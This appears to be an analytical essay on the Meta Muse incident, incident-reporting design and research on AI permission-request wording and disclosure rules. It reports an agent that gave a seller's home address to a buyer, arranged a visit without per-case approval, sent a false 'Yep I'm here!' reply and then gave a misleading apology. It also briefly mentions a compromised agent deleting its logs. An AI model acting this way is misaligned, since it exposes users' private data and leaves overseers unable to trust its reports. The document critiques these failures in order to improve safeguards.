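In September 2026, Meta launched a separate product with a similar name, a personal agent called Muse that acts across a user's apps. Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried it out on a keyboard he was selling through Facebook Marketplace. He said he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

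*Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) relays Business Insider's account of Robb, a seller who had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse then negotiated with a buyer, gave him the address and arranged a visit. Robb was not there and did not know anyone was coming.

The details of the evening come from a message Muse sent Robb late that night. Robb posted a screenshot of it, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to him from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

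Muse's message also said the false reply was Muse's fault ("which is on me"). The Dr. A.I. story used the same agent wording, but here the software produced it. The phrase sounds responsible, but it leaves out Meta, which designed the automatic replies, and Robb, who had switched them on. A language model's apology is also poor evidence of what caused the failure, since the model may not have access to the settings or code responsible.

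Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. That instruction might protect him, but on its own it would not change the product for anyone else. He also wrote on Threads, Meta's own social network, "Just found out it told people my address and agreed a lowball price", and the press picked up the story.

David Singleton, of Meta's Muse team, replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that it had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sataua reports that Meta later talked to Robb about what had gone wrong, and that he and the buyer made amends.

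Singleton and Robb may be talking about different permissions. Robb approved automatic replies and supplied an address for pickups, but he complains that nobody asked him about this particular buyer, price or evening. Arntz warns that an agent may act as if a user who approved automatic replies had also agreed to give out private details and meet people in person. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that Robb's screenshots don't show whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used one he had already given.

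The earlier cases don't settle it either, because they involved other people and only Meta has seen the evidence. If Singleton is right about them, other users had also approved something, been surprised by the result and complained. That would mean that Muse didn't disobey them, but it would also suggest that Meta's permission requests didn't make clear what people were agreeing to.

Headlines simplified the dispute. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* said that Muse had given out the address "without permission", although that was disputed. The buyer seems to have wanted a keyboard, and nobody has suggested that he was an attacker. But Robb says Muse gave him the address when he asked for it, so a burglar might have obtained it the same way.

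### What a useful report would contain

The public accounts of Robb's evening omit many of the details an engineer would need to prevent the next case. A news story can work without them, as long as it has a person and a surprising event.

| Part of the report | Publicly known | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Robb let Muse handle his listings for the day | His exact words and any price limit he set |
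| Access granted | He entered a pickup address and approved automatic replies | What the setup screen told him those replies could include |
| Action | Muse agreed a price, gave the address, arranged a visit and sent a false reply | The order of these steps and any approval request shown to Robb |
| Data involved | His home address | Whether anyone besides this buyer received it |
| Logs | A screenshot of Muse's message | The original conversation and the record of permission checks |
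| Harm | A stranger at his building, a wasted trip, a failed sale and a bad rating | Any later contact from people who have the address |

The entry on data shows why precise records matter. Robb wrote that Muse had told "people" his address, but the news accounts describe one buyer. If several people had asked about the keyboard, he would need to know which of them had his address. Withdrawing Muse's access would not help with that. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, and the same is true of an address a buyer has read.

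The screenshot shows a summary that a language model wrote afterward, which may contain errors or leave out steps, so it can't replace the logs. A platform log recorded as each action happens would show when Muse sent the address, which permission the software relied on, and whether Robb saw a request. It could settle most of the disagreement between him and Singleton.

Reports also need to identify the product precisely. A complaint that "Muse used my information without asking" could be about the image generator or the agent, which would need different fixes.

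### A report button with the log attached

Users can't easily collect all this themselves, but the software could do much of it. For example, each action in an agent's history could have a button that attaches the log and lets the user mark the problem as an error, an unwanted action or a suspected attack.

"Unwanted action" is the most useful of these choices. Robb could have selected it that night without knowing whether Muse had broken a rule, because he knew better than anyone that he did not want a stranger to have his address. If the form had required him to say whether Muse had acted "without permission", he would have had to settle the dispute with Meta before sending it.

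The "suspected attack" option on the report form is less reliable. It could speed up urgent cases, but people often can't recognize an attack even when they notice its effects. Many would choose "error" instead, and the vendor might then file a real attack with ordinary wrong answers. The form should therefore include "not sure", and the vendor should check every attached log for signs of an attack, whatever the user selected.

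A compromised agent might delete the evidence, as HAT-Lab's email agent did, so the platform should keep the log somewhere the agent can't change it. The log may also contain other people's information. In Robb's case it would include the buyer's messages, and for an email assistant it could include medical letters. Users should be able to see what they are sending and remove parts of it. Many will give up if that takes too long, so a short record of actions and permissions would be a better default than the full conversation.

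Users should also get a copy of the record. A company that holds the only copy can conclude that its product followed instructions, and the user cannot check. With a copy, Robb could have shown a journalist or regulator whether a request had appeared.

A mistaken report does less damage than a mistaken refusal. Someone who refuses a harmless request stops the agent from doing useful work, while someone who reports a harmless action takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. False alarms are therefore more acceptable with a reporting button than with a permission request, as long as staff can read all the reports. Attached logs would help staff handle more of them, because software could group the cases in which an agent sent an address under an automatic-reply setting. Two hundred such cases would suggest a problem with the setting, although a single case might be a user's oversight.

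### When the person harmed can't see the failure

A button in the product works only if the person who sees the failure uses the product and the vendor is willing to fix it. With Muse Image, the people whose faces appeared in the pictures were not notified and might never have opened the image generator, so a button inside it would not have helped them.

A later complaint about the Muse agent raises the same difficulty. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading a multi-state investigation in November 2026 into reports that Muse had profiled users and shown them other people's bank balances. Someone who sees a stranger's balance can report it, but the stranger, who has more to lose, doesn't know anything happened. Only a company with the right logs could work out whose balance appeared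 on whose screen. Meta would then have to tell the people whose balances were shown, which a regulator could require.

Public databases let researchers compare failures across companies. *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It attributes the harm to the vendor's default, which enrolled users automatically without their explicit consent. It also notes that withdrawing consent did not remove pictures already made. The entry's summary is AI-generated, however, and can't replace the settings and logs that an investigator would need.

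Where a report should go depends on the cause of the failure and where it happened. The vendor can usually fix an error fastest. If the vendor's default setting caused the problem, a regulator should also get a copy. In a workplace, the employer may need to hear first, because it can disconnect the agent from everyone's accounts.

### Counting reports

The assistant label could make people more or less likely to report failures. They might forgive a helper's mistake and say nothing, or expect more of a helper and complain sooner. Petersen and Almor's study and the one in which managers reviewed ALEX-3's work both collected ratings, but neither counted reports, so they can't show which happens.

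The number of reports alone could also mislead. The share of failures that people report is

share reported = share noticed × share of noticed failures that people report.

Suppose people notice 40 percent of failures by a "message tool" and report a quarter of those, but notice only 20 percent of failures by an "assistant" and report half of those. The vendor would hear about 10 percent of failures in both cases, so the label would seem to make no difference even though it had halved the share of failures people noticed.

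An experiment could separate the two steps by having people sell an invented item through a simulated agent. The agent would be the same for everyone, but half would see it called "your assistant" and the rest "a message tool". In some sessions, it would give a buyer an address that the seller had wanted to keep private. Everyone would have the same report button. The researchers would ask what people had noticed only after the chance to report had passed, so that the question could not prompt a report.

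With about 290 people per label facing the failure, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in reporting from 30 to 20 percent. The sessions without a failure would show how often people reported harmless actions. The researchers could also vary the agent's message after the failure, showing some people "I made a mistake" and others "Automatic replies shared your address." If the second message led more people to report the failure and name the setting, vendors could improve reports by changing one sentence, whatever they called the product.

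## Wording permission requests and explaining how the system works

Companies also choose the words that users read before anything goes wrong. Someone setting up an email assistant may see a permission request with a reason attached, a notice that they are dealing with an AI, or a short introduction to how the software works. Experiments show that the wording of these texts can change how many people agree and how informed they feel, but almost none measured whether people became better at spotting a bad request.

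### The parts of a request

Phone app developers can add a sentence or two to a permission request to explain why the app needs access. In the 2025 study *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel broke these explanations into parts, sorting 720 sentences from popular Android apps by hand. Fifty-eight percent named a specific function, such as searching for gas stations; 12 percent were vague; and 30 percent named no function. Only 2 percent included a promise about how the developer would use the access.

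The researchers then combined the parts into 320 requests for access to a camera, location, microphone or storage. They varied the politeness and point of view, whether the request named a function, whether it stressed what users gained by agreeing or lost by refusing, and what extra information came with it. Each of 960 people saw four requests, imagined that each came from a newly installed app, and allowed or denied it. They also rated how informed and in control they felt, on seven-point scales.

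The plainest request was of the form "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that an average participant would approve it were 1.76 to 1, or 1.76/2.76 = 64 percent. Adding a promise about data multiplied the odds by 1.43, which gives 2.52 to 1, or 72 percent. The other parts convert in the same way:

| Change to the plain request | Approval (64% before) | Felt informed | Felt in control |
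|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that no personal data leaves the phone | 72% | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Reminder that users can change permissions anytime | 69% | No clear change | +0.13 |
| Specific function, such as scanning documents | 66% (not significant) | +0.16 | No clear change |
| Mention of a privacy policy on the website | 65% (not significant) | +0.11 | No clear change |
| "We would like" access | 56% | No clear change | No clear change |

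Elbitar and colleagues made 36 comparisons between wordings, including comparisons of satisfaction ratings, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The results for the promise are strong enough to survive a correction for this, and so is the finding that mentioning a specific function made people feel more informed. The evidence is weaker for the reminder's effect on approval (p = 0.018) and for the effect of mentioning a privacy policy (p = 0.047).

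In *The power of words*, an article from the German research center where Elbitar works, Theobald (2025) tells developers to expect more approvals if they name a specific function. The study doesn't support this advice. Naming a function made people feel better informed, but its effect on approval was too small to distinguish from chance.

### More approvals, no better judgment

No participant faced a request that the researchers had designated as harmful, so the study can't show whether any wording helped people tell good requests from bad ones. For example, suppose one app keeps its promise about data, while a dishonest developer copies the promise word for word and breaks it. The promise would raise approval of each app from 64 to 72 in every 100 people, so more people would let in the dishonest app without being any better able to tell the two apart.

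If the app store checked these promises and let only honest apps display them, and people reacted to the words as before, they would refuse 36 percent of the dishonest requests and 28 percent of the honest ones. The gain would be small and would come from the check rather than the wording. Elbitar and colleagues recommend such checks. They note that people responded to the promise without proof, perhaps because they assumed that app stores already block fraudulent requests.

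Honest wording can also steer people. The reminder that users can change permissions at any time, which is normally true on a phone, made participants feel more in control and probably more willing to agree. But Elbitar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rarely went back to change a permission.

People can feel informed without learning anything. The sentence about the privacy policy contained no link and no facts about the permission, yet participants who saw it felt slightly better informed. People who approved a request also felt more informed than people who refused, by 1.08 points, which is over four times the effect of any wording. Feeling informed may have led them to approve, or it may have come from approving. Either way, a company that surveyed only the users who said yes would overestimate how informed its permission requests make people feel.

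### Losses, gains and offers of help

A permission request can present the same fact as a gain ("With access to your contacts, the app can find your friends") or as a loss ("Without access to your contacts, the app can't find your friends"). In *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023) showed 848 people permission requests with positive, negative or neutral wording. When requests were hard to understand, negative wording made people more likely to disclose personal information, and positive wording made them less likely to. The effect of positive wording surprised the researchers, who suggest that it may have raised suspicion.

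Elbitar and colleagues found no difference in approval between positively and negatively worded permission requests. Their requests may have been easier to understand, since most people know why an app needs a camera to scan a document. But half the requests gave only a vague reason, and they found no sign that wording mattered more for that half.

The two studies lead to conflicting advice. Elbitar and colleagues recommend negative wording because participants were slightly more satisfied with their decisions after reading it (by 0.09 points). Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues treat this kind of framing as a *dark pattern*, a design that pushes users toward a choice. Their warning is more relevant to AI assistants, because a request for "access to your connected services" is probably harder to understand than an app's request for the camera. Wording such as "Without this, your assistant can't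 help you" may push people to agree even if it is true.

Penn State's *How AIs ask for personal information is important for gaining user trust* (2021) describes an experiment closer to the assistant role. The researchers assigned 330 people to versions of a mock website where an AI asked for personal information. In one version, the AI offered to use the information to help the person find news articles. In another, it asked the person to help it improve and grow. A third combined the two messages, and a fourth gave no explanation.

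Power users, meaning people familiar with technology, trusted the AI more when it asked for help and were more willing to give it personal information. They also rated its performance higher, although every version produced the same result. The combined message made power users more worried about privacy and other people less worried, so an average over everyone could have hidden both effects.

Penn State presents these findings as an ethical way to increase trust without tricking people. But the AI that asked for help performed no better than the others, so the extra trust had no basis in its performance. The researchers also suggest wording that makes people more vigilant, which is easier to defend, though the wording would have to differ between groups. The group differences need to be replicated, because each version had only about 80 people even before any split by expertise.

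The experiment also varied how the AI referred to itself, and people trusted it less when it used "I" than when it used "this system". More human-sounding language therefore doesn't always make people less cautious, at least when software asks for their data.

### Asking before acting

An assistant can also state what it is about to do and wait for the user's approval. In *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), employed adults in Germany played a character who needed to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One chatbot filed the request as soon as it had enough details. The other repeated the details and asked for confirmation first. The paper's abstract gives 451 participants, but its analysis covers 462.

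Participants then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, transparency, usefulness and ease of use, and how free they had felt to decide things for themselves. The confirmation step did not significantly change any of the five ratings, though a test of all five together found a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Even with age and gender included, the researchers' model explained only 3.5 percent of the variation in the ratings.

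People who had the final say felt no more in control, possibly because they were filing an imaginary trip for an imaginary employee, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Students who used OpenClaw to email a professor, a more awkward task, strongly wanted it to ask first.

A confirmation step is mainly meant to catch mistakes, and Hennekeuser and colleagues did not report whether it did. If the chatbot had entered the wrong date for some participants, the researchers could have counted how many people corrected it. They may already have some of this evidence, because their system stored every conversation and action. Without such a count, the similar ratings don't show whether confirmation works, and higher ratings wouldn't have either.

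### One request, rewritten

Suppose an email assistant called Maple asks for permission like this:

> To help you stay organized, your assistant needs access to your email.

The following rewrite names the data, the recipient, the action, the duration and how to undo it. It is an illustration, and Maple and its maker are invented:

> Allow Maple to read the emails you received in the last 30 days? Maple will look for unpaid bills and list them. To do this, it will send the emails to its maker, Maple Labs. It can't send, change or delete any email. Access ends at midnight tonight. You can end it sooner or delete Maple Labs' copies in Settings > Email access.

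The studies in this section tested only some of these parts, and they tested them on simpler requests:

| Part | In the rewrite | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Emails from the last 30 days | Elbitar's requests all named the type of access, so the effect of naming it is unknown |
| Recipient | Maple Labs | Not tested |
| Action | List unpaid bills, with no power to send, change or delete | Naming a function made people feel more informed; a promise about data also raised approval |
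| Duration | Until midnight | Not tested |
| Undo | End access or delete the copies | A general reminder increased the sense of control and probably approval; deleting copies was not tested |

The case for the rewrite rests mostly on logic. A malicious assistant could also use the original wording to request ten years of email for an unknown company. Even a careful user could not tell that request from Maple's if both looked the same, but the rewrite makes the differences visible.

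A permission request works only if its text is true. The email provider should therefore write the request, based on the access it is about to grant, rather than let the assistant's maker describe that access. The request should say "It can't send email" only if a technical limit prevents the assistant from sending it, because otherwise the statement is only a promise.

The rewrite could also make people too willing to agree. Finding unpaid bills is a good reason to read email, and people tend to share data they believe an assistant needs, even if they're wrong about that. If Maple asked for ten years of email to find this month's bills, some people might agree because the purpose is sensible, without noticing the date range.

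Length is another problem. Elbitar and colleagues allowed only one piece of extra information per request, partly to avoid overloading readers, and they advise developers with little space to start with the most effective pieces. But a promise can be effective because it wins approval. To help users catch harmful requests, developers should probably put the data and the recipient first, since those details are most likely to differ between harmless and harmful requests.

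A test would show some people the original wording and others the rewrite. Both groups would see harmless requests and harmful ones, such as requests to read too many years of email or to send it to an unrelated company. If the rewrite works, the people who see it will refuse more of the harmful requests than the other group and accept about as many of the harmless ones.

### Explaining how a language model works

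A company can also explain how the software works. Chen and colleagues, whose companion video led people to credit language models with more thinking and feeling, tested whether a technical explanation would have the opposite effect. Their machine video used an example to show how a model produces text by predicting the next word. The tool video suggested everyday uses, such as summarizing text, and the companion video presented models as social partners able to connect with people. The videos had the same narrator and animation style. Afterward, the 470 participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

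The companion group averaged 5.00 for thinking and 2.15 for feeling, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 for everyone else. Ratings for bodily states, such as being tired, did not change. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so the viewers drew wider conclusions than the video stated. It appeared again nine months later in the follow-up with 604 people.

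Compared with no video, the machine video did not weaken people's beliefs that models think or feel. Ratings for feeling may have already been too low to fall much, but ratings for thinking had plenty of room to fall. Explaining next-word prediction is therefore unlikely to undo the impression that a chatbot thinks.

All three videos made people more confident in their judgments about models' minds. Their average confidence rating was 4.95 if they had watched a video, compared with 4.47 if they had watched none. The machine video also made people feel more positive about language models and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

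Despite this confidence, the machine group reacted most strongly when the fictional model Theta contradicted itself. A technical explanation may help people respond to a warning sign they can see. But an assistant that quietly sends email to its maker may give no visible sign, and understanding next-word prediction doesn't tell users who receives their messages.

### Explaining what could go wrong

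Seymour and Such tested explanations of what could go wrong with an assistant. They analyzed 1,290 of the 1,314 survey responses they received from voice assistant owners in the UK. Each person read about an imaginary assistant that worked offline, used its maker's online services, or used both those services and third-party skills. Everyone read how the assistant carried out a command, and most also read about one or more of its reliability, privacy and security. They then rated their concerns on seven-point scales.

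The reliability information, which the researchers call "trust" information, covered problems such as accidental recordings and misheard orders. People who read it were often more worried about whether the assistant would work properly. That is a sensible reaction to learning about faults, so lower trust doesn't mean the explanation failed.

Seymour and Such also conclude that privacy explanations reduce privacy concerns, but their results support this less clearly. People who read only the privacy information were less worried about a privacy breach than people who read only about reliability (by 0.66 points) or only about security (by 0.61 points). But they did not differ significantly from people who read only the basic description, so it is unclear whether the privacy text reassured its readers or the other texts worried theirs. The study does show that the privacy information didn't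 alarm people, even though some of it described recordings on the provider's servers.

People rated a security incident such as fraud 0.56 points more likely for an assistant described as using its maker's online services than for one described as working offline, and another 0.27 points more likely if it also used third-party skills. The students and online workers who mistook skills for Amazon's own functions may therefore have cared who provided them but missed the signs that it was another company.

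Seymour and Such then asked participants to explain the assistant as if to a friend, and analyzed 400 of the answers. People usually remembered that a spoken phrase activates the assistant, and many described misheard commands. One in six participants had also read a warning that a malicious skill might copy another skill's name or collect personal information without permission. That would be about 67 of the 400 people, and none of them mentioned the warning.

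Leaving something out of a short answer doesn't prove that a person has forgotten it. The minimum length was only about 35 words, and participants could reread the description before answering. Still, they mostly described accidents. A friend relying on these answers would get a threat model that covers an assistant mishearing, but not a stranger trying to deceive its user.

Seymour and Such suggest using analogies to explain unfamiliar risks and giving people information when they need it. For a skill that copies another skill's name, the analogy might be a caller who pretends to be from the bank. It would be most useful when the user is about to open an unfamiliar skill and can still decide not to.

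### What Article 50 requires

Telling users that they are dealing with an AI is separate from telling them that it can read their email. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the first. Companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and careful person. There is also an exception for some law enforcement systems. Article 50(1) does not require companies to state what data the AI can access, who receives it or what actions the AI can take.

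This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* web page, which shows the text as of 27 July, marks only paragraph 7, on codes of practice, as amended. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the rule covers chatbots and AI agents. People must get the notice at the start of their first interaction, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The delay until 2 December for older systems applied only to the separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

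The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding. When the Commission approved their content in July, it planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

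According to the guidelines, the transparency rules are meant to reduce risks such as impersonation, deception and fraud. For someone who has just installed an "AI assistant", a notice that it is an AI adds little. The notice is more useful to the people the assistant writes to. The man who came to buy Matt Robb's keyboard received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", and he might have been more cautious had he known it came from software. That sale took place in Canada, outside the EU, but agents can write to strangers anywhere. Conventus Law reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent would have to identify itself wherever contact with people was reasonably foreseeable.

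Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers part of the second disclosure. It requires companies to tell people why they are collecting personal data, who will receive it and how long they will keep it. Companies usually put this in a privacy policy, which most users accept without reading, as Seymour and Such point out. A request like Maple's would show people the same information when they decide whether to share their email.
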